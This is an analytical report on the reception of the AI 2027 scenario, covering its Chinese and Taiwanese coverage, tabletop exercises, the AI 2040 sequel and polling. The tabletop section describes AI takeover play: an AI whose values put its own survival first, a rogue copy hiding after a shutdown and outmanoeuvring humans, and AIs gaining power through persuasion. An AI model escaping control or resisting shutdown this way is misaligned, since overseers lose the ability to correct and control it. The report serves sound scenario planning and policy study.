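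Most of the Chinese-language coverage came from individual bloggers, video makers and forum users. The exception was an article by AI Era (新智元), a technology outlet with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat. The large financial site Sina Finance and the state media outlet The Paper also carried the article. AI Era said in the headline that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn people into "NPCs", the background characters in a video game.

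AI Era also quoted Ali Farhadi and Kevin Roose as doubters and reported Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe. All of this had appeared the day before in Roose's *New York Times* article, which was probably AI Era's source. Chinese writers also seem to have copied one another, so the nine items are not all independent readings of the scenario. Several called it a 76-page document, although it has 71 pages.

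| Item | Where it appeared | Recorded views | What happened to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Era's article | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Unknown | Removed |
| Discussion thread | Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 | Argued about at length |
| Walkthrough by 7okis | Bilibili, a video site | 105 | Most early scenes kept |
| Extract from Patel's interview | Bilibili | 844 | Extract ends before the part on China |
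| Post by "AI Fish PhD" | Weibo, a microblog | Not given | Race mentioned briefly |
| Liu Wei's post | Personal blog | Not given | Kept, under a nickname |
| "A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin, a blogging site | 24 | Kept, including the theft and Taiwan |
| Liu Pangpang's post | Tencent News | Not given | One line and a joke |
| Summary on Yumiok | Personal blog | Not given | Removed |

Audience engagement was low for most items, though the survey describes it as low "across the board". The Zhihu thread had more than 99% of the views the researchers could count, and they could not count AI Era's readers.

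### What the retellings changed

AI Era gave its readers a chronological outline of AI 2027. The outline skips from early 2026 to late 2026, leaving out the chapter in which China wakes up to the importance of AI, and then to March 2027, leaving out the theft of Agent-2 by Chinese spies. It also says that Agent-2 is created that March, a month after the spies steal it in the original. Readers who saw only the outline could not have noticed this mistake, because the outline doesn't mention the theft.

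The cuts spare China embarrassment, but they also change the story. Without DeepCent close behind, the Oversight Committee has little reason to keep using Agent-4, so the scenario becomes a story about a reckless company rather than two governments trapped in a race.

Liu Pangpang called the scenario scaremongering but worth reading. He left out OpenBrain and DeepCent but kept a line saying that China "fully awakens" in mid-2026, and asked whether it had already woken up ahead of schedule.

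Liu Wei's much longer post kept nearly everything AI Era had removed. It covers the pooling of Chinese research, the stolen weights, China's failure to catch up and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers. Liu Wei called the country "East Big" (东大), which the researchers considered a light disguise. He also added his own doubts about energy and training data, and compared the scenario's dates with later forecasts. But he followed the story only to October 2027 and omitted the slowdown ending, in which people keep control. He used WordPress, which is difficult to run from mainland China, so the researchers wondered whether he lived elsewhere.

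The post on Juejin was shorter, and the researchers judged it the most faithful. It described both endings and explained how competition pushes both countries to neglect safety. The researchers thought that calling the scenario science fiction allowed the post's author to discuss forbidden subjects. It may have, but Marcus and other American critics, who did not face censorship, also called AI 2027 fiction.

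### Did the writers censor themselves?

People in China could open the AI 2027 website without a VPN. This surprised the researchers, because the scenario includes a coup against the Communist Party. Since the state had not blocked the original, they inferred that writers had removed the sensitive parts themselves, for fear of losing their accounts or worse. They said they could not tell whether an author, an editor, a publisher or an official had made the cuts in AI Era's article, and warned against reading too much into one case.

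A year later, Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, published a larger study, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). He collected 61 mainland Chinese items about four Western texts on advanced AI, more than 20 of them about AI 2027. Duff agreed that contributors or editors had probably chosen to make the omissions without state instruction. He based this partly on the first survey, so the two studies are not fully independent.

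His clearest example is a translation of Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" published by Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet. The translation was nearly complete but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. Lack of space doesn't explain cutting one paragraph from a very long essay. The known cuts to AI 2027 are weaker evidence, because the writers summarizing it had to drop most of its 71 pages anyway.

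The omissions may also have more ordinary explanations. Duff suggests that these audiences care more about new technology than about rivalry between states. People who copied one cautious writer would also repeat that writer's omissions without having made any decision about China themselves. The Patel extract is especially weak evidence of censorship. The survey counts it because the sections on China, misalignment and control are missing, but the video is the first 46 minutes of a very long interview, and anyone who stopped adding subtitles at that point would have produced the same video. The researchers checked that the account had not posted the rest, but this doesn't show why it stopped.

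Duff found that 60% of the items about AI 2027 mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing, as did five or six of the nine early items. The researchers wrote that Chinese-language reporting had "surgically excised" the sensitive elements, which fits AI Era's article far better than the coverage as a whole. Only 18% of the items about Amodei's essay, which attacks the Communist Party more directly, mentioned the competition. The difference may reflect writers avoiding political trouble, but the competition is also harder to leave out of AI 2027 because so much of the plot depends on it.

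The researchers hoped that censorship might show how the Chinese government views AGI. If the government came to see AGI as a security priority, they expected it to block foreign forecasts more consistently, control domestic discussion more tightly and promote an official line on China's AI. Readers on LessWrong doubted that censorship was so informative. One pointed out that the Chinese firewall uses a list of banned sites and can take months to add even popular ones, and another guessed that the censors had simply not seen AI 2027. A third thought that a shrewd censor might want officials to read a warning about a disaster that would also hit China.

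The scenario still appeared to be freely accessible when Duff wrote in May 2026. By then the censors had had more than a year to find it, so it was less plausible that they had missed it. The government may have considered the site harmless, useful or too obscure to bother with, and each of these would imply something different about its view of AGI.

### Objections to China's role

The Zhihu thread contained much more open argument than the articles. Many contributors objected to the scenario making China the antagonist. One called it "full of anti-China sentiments" and asked why former OpenAI staff should hate China when, by the contributor's figure, 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants. A few responded with nationalism of their own, urging Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States.

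Others raised objections similar to those of the scenario's American critics. A user called Hu Yiming described the scenario as part of an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI. Hu accepted that AI might progress quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about alignment, its treatment of chip controls and the wisdom of developing AGI in secret. Two users dismissed it as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that its purpose was to influence American policy. Another was also critical but took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions.

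One commenter on the LessWrong version of the survey thought the words "stealing weights" were a large part of what put Chinese readers off. The commenter expected them to take the theft as one more accusation against their country and stop reading before the argument about the race. The commenter argued that a scenario in which Chinese laboratories compete with good models of their own would have been more persuasive, because the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and of Chinese electric cars had convinced people that China can innovate.

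This is a sensible criticism of how the story is told, though it doesn't show that the theft is implausible. AI 2027 warns that neither country can safely win a race, but this warning is of little use if readers in one country decide early on that the authors are hostile to them. The rivalry that gave officials in Washington a reason to hurry also gave people on Zhihu a reason to distrust the forecast.

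Published articles were generally less hostile than the reaction on Zhihu. Duff classified 85% of his 61 items as neutral, meaning they took no position on what they described. That figure covers all four texts, and he doesn't give a separate one for AI 2027.

### Taiwan

Business Weekly Taiwan ran a column about AI 2027 on 24 April 2025, and the columnist posted an English version under the survey. The column opens with President Trump's tariffs, then introduces Kokotajlo as OpenAI's former in-house futurist and reviews his 2021 predictions. It reports his projection that AI will be very good at deception by 2027 and could escape human control by 2030 if governments and companies race to beat their competitors. The columnist worries that tariffs will divert money from safety, and recommends small, reliable models trained on carefully chosen data, which AI 2027 does not propose.

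The column mentions China only as the target of American chip controls. It leaves out DeepCent, the theft, and Taiwan's role in the scenario as a source of the chips that China smuggles. A Taiwanese magazine does not have to satisfy Beijing's censors, yet its short summary omitted much the same material as AI Era's. One column proves little, but it shows that a writer may leave out the Chinese plot simply to save space or focus on the technology.

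In an interview, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, contrasted the scenario with a more cooperative future. Tang praised systems such as Community Notes, which lets social media users add context to misleading posts, and hoped that stronger AI would strengthen such tools. Tang said people and AI might then "become superintelligence together", unlike in the "dominating view of AI 2027". The interviewer seems to have raised the comparison first. The columnist linked to a copy of the column in the same online archive that holds this interview, so both may come from Tang, and they may not be two separate Taiwanese opinions.

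### Later coverage and official warnings

Duff estimated that Chinese coverage of AI 2027 had been read more than a million times. His estimate is much higher than the first survey would suggest, mainly because he covered a longer period and included more articles from large technology and finance outlets.

AI Era was still covering the AI Futures Project in November 2026. Its article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), carried by 凤凰网, reported that the project now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The team estimated that AI was already making models improve 1.7 times as fast as they historically had, about five months earlier than in the scenario. The article presented the evidence carefully, giving the results of three forecasting methods, which ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, and explaining that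 Anthropic had removed from the public version of METR's investigation much of the material outsiders would need to check the estimate.

Chinese readers of this article learned more about the forecast's return to earlier dates than most Western newspaper readers did. The article names OpenBrain but doesn't mention the race with China, which is hardly a suspicious omission in an article about the forecast.

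Duff thought such coverage could affect policy. He cited research by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, on how academics, journalists and company researchers in China absorb foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking. AI 2027 could plausibly influence policy this way, but Duff did not trace whether it had. The only state-affiliated attention he found for AI 2027 was The Paper's, whereas a state-backed think tank had discussed "Superintelligence Strategy", another of the four texts he examined. He studied the media, so his findings don't show whether Chinese academics or officials have cited the scenario elsewhere.

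Official concern about losing control of AI became more visible in late 2026. In September, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same dangers. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

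The *Qiushi* essay is not known to cite AI 2027. Its warning resembles the scenario, but the idea of an intelligence explosion dates back to the 1960s. The essay also does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese companies talk openly about building the feedback loop at the centre of the scenario. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

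## Planning exercises and later scenarios

AI 2027 has most visibly influenced people who were already trying to plan for advanced AI. Some have role-played events that begin partway through its story, and others have written scenarios or games that build on it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a follow-up, AI 2040, which recommends a course of action instead of making a prediction. Several well-known texts look similar to AI 2027 but have no documented connection with it.

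### How the tabletop exercise works

The AI Futures Project used role-playing sessions to help write AI 2027 and still offers them. It reports more than 30 sessions of the game, which takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Thirty sessions of that size have room for 240 to 420 players, far fewer people than watched the 80,000 Hours film. But the players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who are better placed than most viewers to act on what they learn.

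The game originally began in April 2027 on the scenario's timeline, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy. The designers chose this moment because they thought it was the last one their forecast could describe with any confidence. They doubted that governments would intervene much before then, or that any company's security would keep China out. After that, they expected governments to consider extreme measures, so they let the players decide what happens.

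Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to a local session, describes a version that starts in January 2028. The leading American company now has an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as its best engineers. The session runs as follows:

1. Each player takes a role, such as the US government, China, the AI company's leaders, its safety team, the press and public, or the AIs themselves.
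2. The players spend about half an hour on a turn, which represents one to three months. They act as they think their character really would, given what it knows and wants.
3. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides whether disputed actions succeed, rolling dice when the result is uncertain.
4. The next turn begins with more capable AI.

A four-hour session has time for at most eight turns, so it covers no more than two years and possibly as little as eight months.

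The person playing the AI also rolls dice at the start to find out what the AI values. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who had commented on a draft of AI 2027, describes doing this in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He played with about a dozen people, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one man representing the entire AI safety community. The dice gave his AI values that were not malicious but put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

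### What players say they learned

According to the AI Futures Project, most sessions end with somebody building superintelligence, which may or may not follow human intentions. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. This variety suggests that the players are not simply acting out one of AI 2027's two endings.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a session in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI rebelled openly, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for, and they shut it down around the world. But securing everything took them a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. The players lost, and most agreed afterwards that the copy would probably have outmanoeuvred them. The lesson for members of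 Congress who want a legal power to switch AI off is that the power may be useless if officials take too long to use it.

Another player took part in two variants. The humans paused AI development and won easily when the American government was competent and frightened of AI, but the AIs won easily when it was the Chinese government instead. China had less computing power and fewer allies, so it had little to offer an American government that was willing to accept the risk. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, though it had little time because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

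These results are not evidence about when superintelligence will arrive or how hard it will be to control, because the designers largely set both in the rules. In Adler's session, AI improved at the pace of AI 2027 whatever the players thought of it. The player in the two variants noticed that the AIs gained power largely through persuasion and wasn't sure that real ones would be so persuasive. A person playing a superintelligence has only human ideas, as Adler admitted, so the game could understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

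The facilitator's judgement also matters a great deal. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* includes a comment from someone who had played the AI Futures Project's game for more than six hours and a similar one for an hour and a half. This player learned about as much from the shorter game, and was frustrated that in both games the outcome of a creative plan depended on a game master's hurried decision.

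The exercise is probably most useful for showing people how a situation looks from another position. A player acting for China will look for ways to break an agreement that the American player thought was safe, whereas in a written scenario the author decides what everyone does.

### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a similar test for policies. Anyone with a proposal should write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what would happen next and whether everyone involved is still acting in their own interest. If they cannot write one, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

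One of its examples is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the example, Congress passes the law in 2026 and events follow AI 2027. By late 2027 OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster, and must either risk losing control of it or lose the lead to DeepCent. The law may have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it has little effect on this decision, because the company fears losing the race and nobody will be able to sue after a catastrophe.

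A supporter of the law could reply that it is meant for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, after which the courts would still exist. The AI Futures Project accepts this and criticizes only people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still propose liability. Senator Josh Hawley's liability proposal makes more sense, because he was mostly worried about attacks by AI agents.

The same method exposes gaps in the plan to "beat China" to AGI. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do after winning if China were only a year behind. America could sabotage Chinese laboratories, license its AI to China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and then face a rival with the same technology. A politician who promises only to win the race hasn't chosen among these options.

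Scenario scrutiny also changed the team's own plans. In an early version of AI 2040, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an emergency programme to develop it.

Readers of the AI Futures Project blog raised two objections. One reader thought it was pointless to assume that governments follow their interests when President Trump's tariffs and export policies seemed to depend on his mood. Kokotajlo replied that a plan can rely on irrational behaviour if its author explains why to expect it. The other objection was that a scenario rests on the unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to order and enforce a pause, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

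A story's author also controls what happens in it, and a skilled one could make a bad policy appear to work. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A blueprint doesn't prove the building is sound, but a client would be foolish to hire a builder who didn't have one.

### Later scenarios and games

The first replies to AI 2027, some of them hoping for the team's prize, came within weeks. Later work is less directly a response, and the evidence for a connection varies:

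| Work | Connection with AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Keeps its companies and changes its assumptions |
| Contrary Research's role-playing game | Describes its world as inspired by AI 2027 |
| "Europe 2031" | Kokotajlo calls it clearly inspired by AI 2027 |
| AI 2040 | Sequel by largely the same team |
| Center for Future Generations' scenarios | Began earlier, with informal contact between the teams |
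| RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises | Similar format, no known debt |
| UK Government Office for Science's scenarios | First developed in 2023 |
| Citrini's and Shumer's texts, February 2026 | No known acknowledgement |

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) replaces OpenBrain's clear lead in AI 2027 with the closer competition that existed by the start of 2026. Two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each only a month behind OpenBrain. The scenario also changes what happens after OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned. David Sacks had cited close competition as a reason to doubt the danger, and this scenario depicts what could happen if the competition continues and the AIs become superhuman anyway.

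Contrary Research made a simpler game for a retreat. Five teams play global powers, and an AI game master processes their decisions and tells them what happened. The game has no dice, so the AI decides each outcome based on what it judges plausible.

The Center for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published a set of scenarios called Advanced AI: Possible Futures to help policymakers. AI 2027's fame could not have inspired the project, because CFG worked on it from August 2024 to April 2025 and did nearly all the work before AI 2027 was public. Kokotajlo's earlier work did have some influence, as CFG's researchers studied his 2021 post for its close attention to computing power and competition between organisations. They also exchanged informal feedback with other scenario projects, including AI 2027.

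CFG's researchers listed 25 developments that might affect important decisions and reduced them to nine, such as automated AI research, a treaty, and a narrow American lead over China. They treated each as either happening or not, which gives 512 combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. This method is better for covering a range of possibilities, while AI 2027's step-by-step approach is better for checking whether one decision really leads to another.

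The UK Government Office for Science combined factors in a similar way to build its scenarios about AI in 2030. The office first developed them in 2023, so AI 2027 cannot have been their source.

RAND's exercises are closer in form to the tabletop game. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which players, led by someone acting as national security adviser, advise the US president during a crisis involving advanced AI. Chessen is also listed among the people who commented on AI 2027, so there was some contact. But governments and armies have used such exercises for generations, so RAND could have had the idea without AI 2027.

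The evidence of influence is weaker for two texts that spread widely in February 2026. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by the investment research firm Citrini Research, imagines an economic crisis caused by AI that works too well. Like AI 2027, it describes the near future as if it had already happened, but it is about jobs and markets rather than an AI that escapes control. "Something Big Is Happening", by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, is a personal essay telling people outside the industry to prepare for rapid change. Neither Citrini nor Shumer is known to have acknowledged AI 2027. The scenario may have made readers more receptive to both texts, but by then improvements in AI tools had given both writers plenty of other material.

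### AI 2040: from prediction to recommendation

AI 2040: Plan A came out on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo told Frazier that AI 2027 had attracted much more attention than expected and that the team wanted to build on its success. The team had intended to publish recommendations anyway, as Kokotajlo had told Saffron Huang in 2025, but the first scenario's popularity seems to have encouraged the team to write another long story instead of an ordinary policy paper.

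The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan that the team thinks should happen, according to the launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The scenario assumes that governments choose the recommended policies, then tries to predict the consequences honestly. In the scenario, those policies delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen led the project, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead joined as authors, and Scott Alexander also worked on it.

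The story makes AI a central issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner then has to choose between five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| B | Slows down a little and holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or even attack |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up its lead over China |
| D | Races as fast as possible |
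| S | Agrees with other countries to stop frontier development |

Under Plan A, the two countries make their deal in 2029. Inspectors from several countries monitor new data centres for AI research, and these centres publish what they do so that anyone can see how companies train their models. Separate data centres answer customers' questions in private, and their chips have slow connections that make training on them very inefficient. Openness lets each government check on the other, and it helps dozens of companies catch up so that no single company or country controls the most powerful AI.

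The team worried about what would happen if the deal collapsed after years of building data centres. In Lawfare's *Scaling Laws Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster. A hundredfold increase would make it nine or ten times faster, so a year's progress would take between five and six weeks. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, called this stock of chips "dry tinder". The team proposes letting either America or China destroy the new data centres remotely. As a cruder safeguard, America would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

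Kokotajlo didn't expect governments to adopt all this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives one reason for publishing the plan anyway. Kokotajlo meant it as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it would lead to a better outcome.

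### How its reception compared

AI 2040 seems to have reached fewer people than AI 2027, though the team does not appear to have published visitor numbers. Its launch post received 200 likes on the team's blog, barely more than the 188 for a technical post about the forecasting model the previous December. AI 2027 also had the advantages of surprise and a frightening ending, which are easier to turn into a headline than AI 2040's treaty with inspectors. When Rodriguez and Cox presented an 80,000 Hours interview about AI 2040, they still introduced Kokotajlo by mentioning the earlier scenario and its most famous reader, Vance.

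The arguments about it were different too. Critics of AI 2027 had mostly asked whether events could move so fast. Many still asked this about AI 2040, but others now asked whether the plan was desirable and whether any government would agree to it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of responses, including these disagreements:

- The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the premise so implausible that he did not know where to begin, and thought neither side could understand the other's intuitions about superintelligence.
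- The writer Ramez Naam agreed that the authors wanted to avoid authoritarianism but thought controls on computing power would lead to it.
- Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubted it would work as written but hoped the attempt might persuade leaders to stop development altogether.
- Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said he would side with the critics if AI were an ordinary technology and lean towards the authors if superintelligence were due by 2030. He did not know which was true.

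Buterin's answer explains much of the dispute. Naam would need evidence of a fast takeoff before accepting the drawbacks of Plan A, while the authors think waiting for such evidence could leave too little time to act.

Named staff at AI companies also seem to have commented more openly on Plan A than on AI 2027. Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of the plan but liked its emphasis on sharing information widely. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thought it fixed too much in advance and left too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accuses him of seriously misrepresenting the proposal but thanks Davidson, Richard Ngo and another critic for constructive objections.

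Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped improve the plan, objected that so much talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful idea. Kokotajlo told Frazier that Ngo might be right, and explained that he had used the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already thought that way. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China, since strong American regulation could come first and make a deal easier. When he testified to the Senate in September, he recommended steps that Congress could begin without China.

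*What's the plan for Plan A legislation* raised the question of how any of this would become law, and one response was that public alarm was building towards a full stop, not a complicated treaty. In the *AI 2040* discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff read such scenarios and that writing them raises the authors' standing. Tremlett thought that if Kokotajlo had not written AI 2027, Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview him. This guess is a plausible account of how the first scenario helped the second get a hearing.

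### The problem with a long chain of steps

Critics of both scenarios argue that a story can be convincing at every step and still be very unlikely. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11%. Even at 90% each, it is only about 35%. A reader who finds every step plausible may therefore be far too confident in the whole scenario.

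Detail makes this problem worse because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project itself warns about this effect, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. A scenario also hides its writers' doubts, because they cannot keep interrupting the story to give the odds of each event.

Mowshowitz defends AI 2040 by arguing that a story without any unlikely events would be even less likely. AI 2027 had defended its invented surprises the same way. The steps may also support one another, which Marcus's calculation had ignored. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance, and each of the other nine has a 95% chance once it happens, the chance of all ten rises to about 50%. Critics who multiply probabilities have to estimate each step's probability given the earlier ones, which is harder than estimating it alone.

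AI 2027's general warning could be right even if its specific plot is unlikely. Improbable steps matter more for a plan like AI 2040, which fails if any essential step fails. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to AI 2040 was that "too many low probability things have to go right". He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that AI 2040 was still the best plan available. Greenblatt argues that only verification and openness are essential and that a partial version would still help. If a plan had just two essential steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that both would succeed would be 64%.

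The other answer is to write more scenarios. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post published the day after AI 2040, calls for detailed stories about rival plans, including an indefinite halt, regulation that starts in America, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international project to build advanced AI. A policy that works in several of these scenarios is safer than one that depends on a particular future.

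Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is the Battle of Midway in 1942. He told Frazier that Japanese commanders rehearsed their attack, and the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming, but the Americans did know and had ships waiting.

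## What is known about its effect on expectations

Nobody has shown that AI 2027 changed what the public expects from AI. National polls are too imprecise to detect a change in the views of an audience that size, and there seems to be no published experiment in which people read or watched it. Experts' forecasts have moved towards earlier dates since April 2025, but they had been doing so for years, and experts who explain the change mostly cite what AI has done.

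### What evidence of influence would look like

To show that the scenario changed expectations, one needs evidence that people came across it, that their expectations then changed, and that the change would not have happened anyway. Visits and views show that people came across it. To show a change, a survey has to include the same question, in the same words, before and after 3 April 2025, and few surveys did.

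The hardest part of measuring the scenario's effect on expectations is ruling out other causes, because AI kept improving after the scenario came out. The best way to do this is an experiment that shows the film to randomly chosen people and compares them with people who did not see it. The same news reaches both groups, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the film. Without an experiment, the next best evidence is a change in expectations within days of the scenario's release, before much else had happened.

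### What the polls show

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In March 2025, shortly before the scenario came out, 37% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2025) found that this had risen to 43% by the end of June.

The timing fits, but the rise is barely larger than chance could produce. The June poll of 1,112 adult citizens has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two polls of that size has a margin of nearly 6. Concern had also been as high before. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned in April 2023, and a YouGov poll of 1,989 people that November found 43%, the same level as in June 2025. The figure then fell to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs.

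In 2023 YouGov tested whether its question was leading by changing the wording and the order of the questions, and 46% of respondents were still concerned about AI. In the same research, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, so many people who say they are concerned about AI worry more about other things.

The scenario's audience in June 2025 was also too small to explain the rise. Six per cent of about 265 million US adults is 16 million people. The website had received about a million visitors from around the world by then, and the 80,000 Hours film had not come out.

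Other answers in the June poll suggest that Americans' views of AI were worsening more generally. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34% to 40% between December 2024 and March 2025, before AI 2027 came out, and then to 47% by June. People also became more worried about deepfakes and less inclined to trust AI's accuracy, neither of which has much to do with the scenario. However, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. AI 2027 is unlikely to have caused that drop, since it describes AI automating programming within two years.

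Polls with other questions show different trends. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known, and has hardly changed since. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025, then rose again. The largest recent change is in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked whether AI would reduce job opportunities.

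| What US respondents said | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | 56% (April) | 70% (March) |

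One could credit AI 2027 with an effect by picking the question about jobs, or dismiss it by picking Pew's. Even the 14-point rise in worry about jobs is too big for the scenario to explain. It represents about 37 million adults, while the 80,000 Hours film had a little over 10 million views worldwide by March 2026. If every view had come from a different American who then changed their mind, the film would still account for less than a third of the rise.

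None of these questions is about when powerful AI will arrive. The Sentience Institute, which surveys Americans about AI, asked about that in 2023. The median adult expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five, which is about when superintelligence arrives in AI 2027. If these answers are taken literally, the scenario could hardly have shortened the typical American's timeline. But the survey did not define its terms, and many people may have had something much less powerful in mind.

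Swedes gave very different answers when the questions described the technology. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024, in which 1,026 of 4,046 randomly sampled adults took part. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people, and those who did generally expected this to take more than 20 years. Slightly more, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, perhaps because people find such machines easier to imagine than ones that can do every type of job.

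The Swedish survey is a useful baseline because it ended less than six months before AI 2027 came out, but no repeat seems to have appeared. In a repeat with the same sample size, the share expecting uncontrollable superintelligence would have to change by about four percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a large rise would not show whether the scenario, the news or people's own use of AI had caused it.

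### Why a real effect could stay hidden

Suppose that 4 million of the 265 million adults in the United States saw the scenario in some form, and that a fifth of them became concerned about extinction as a result. The scenario would then have changed the minds of 800,000 people, which would be remarkable for a single story. But they would be only 0.3% of adults, so a national poll that stood at 37% would rise to 37.3%.

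A pollster would need to interview roughly 200,000 people before the scenario was published and another 200,000 afterward to distinguish that rise from chance. YouGov's unusually large poll of April 2023 interviewed about 20,000. Even if all 4 million had changed their minds, the rise would be 1.5 points, well within the margin of error of an ordinary poll. Polls that show no change therefore cannot rule out that AI 2027 had an effect.

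If pollsters asked people whether they had seen AI 2027, about 17 people in a sample the size of YouGov's in June 2025 would say yes, which is too few to analyse. Those people would also differ from everyone else in other ways, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to click on a film about it.

### Experiments with similar material

An experiment could easily detect the same effect. If 500 people watched the film, 500 watched something unrelated, and a fifth of the first group became concerned, the gap between the groups would be about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI 2027, either the film or the written scenario. Several studies of other warnings about AI give some idea of what it might find.

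The study closest in subject is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees heard a talk and a conversation between two sides, then asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. No self-described expert raised theirs, and 20% lowered it, though in a survey this small that may be only one or two people.

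If AI 2027 works similarly, it probably changed the views of newcomers who found the film on YouTube more than those of the forecasters and officials who read the website. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the general public. There was no comparison group, and the second survey recorded people's views as the event ended, when the speakers were still fresh in their minds.

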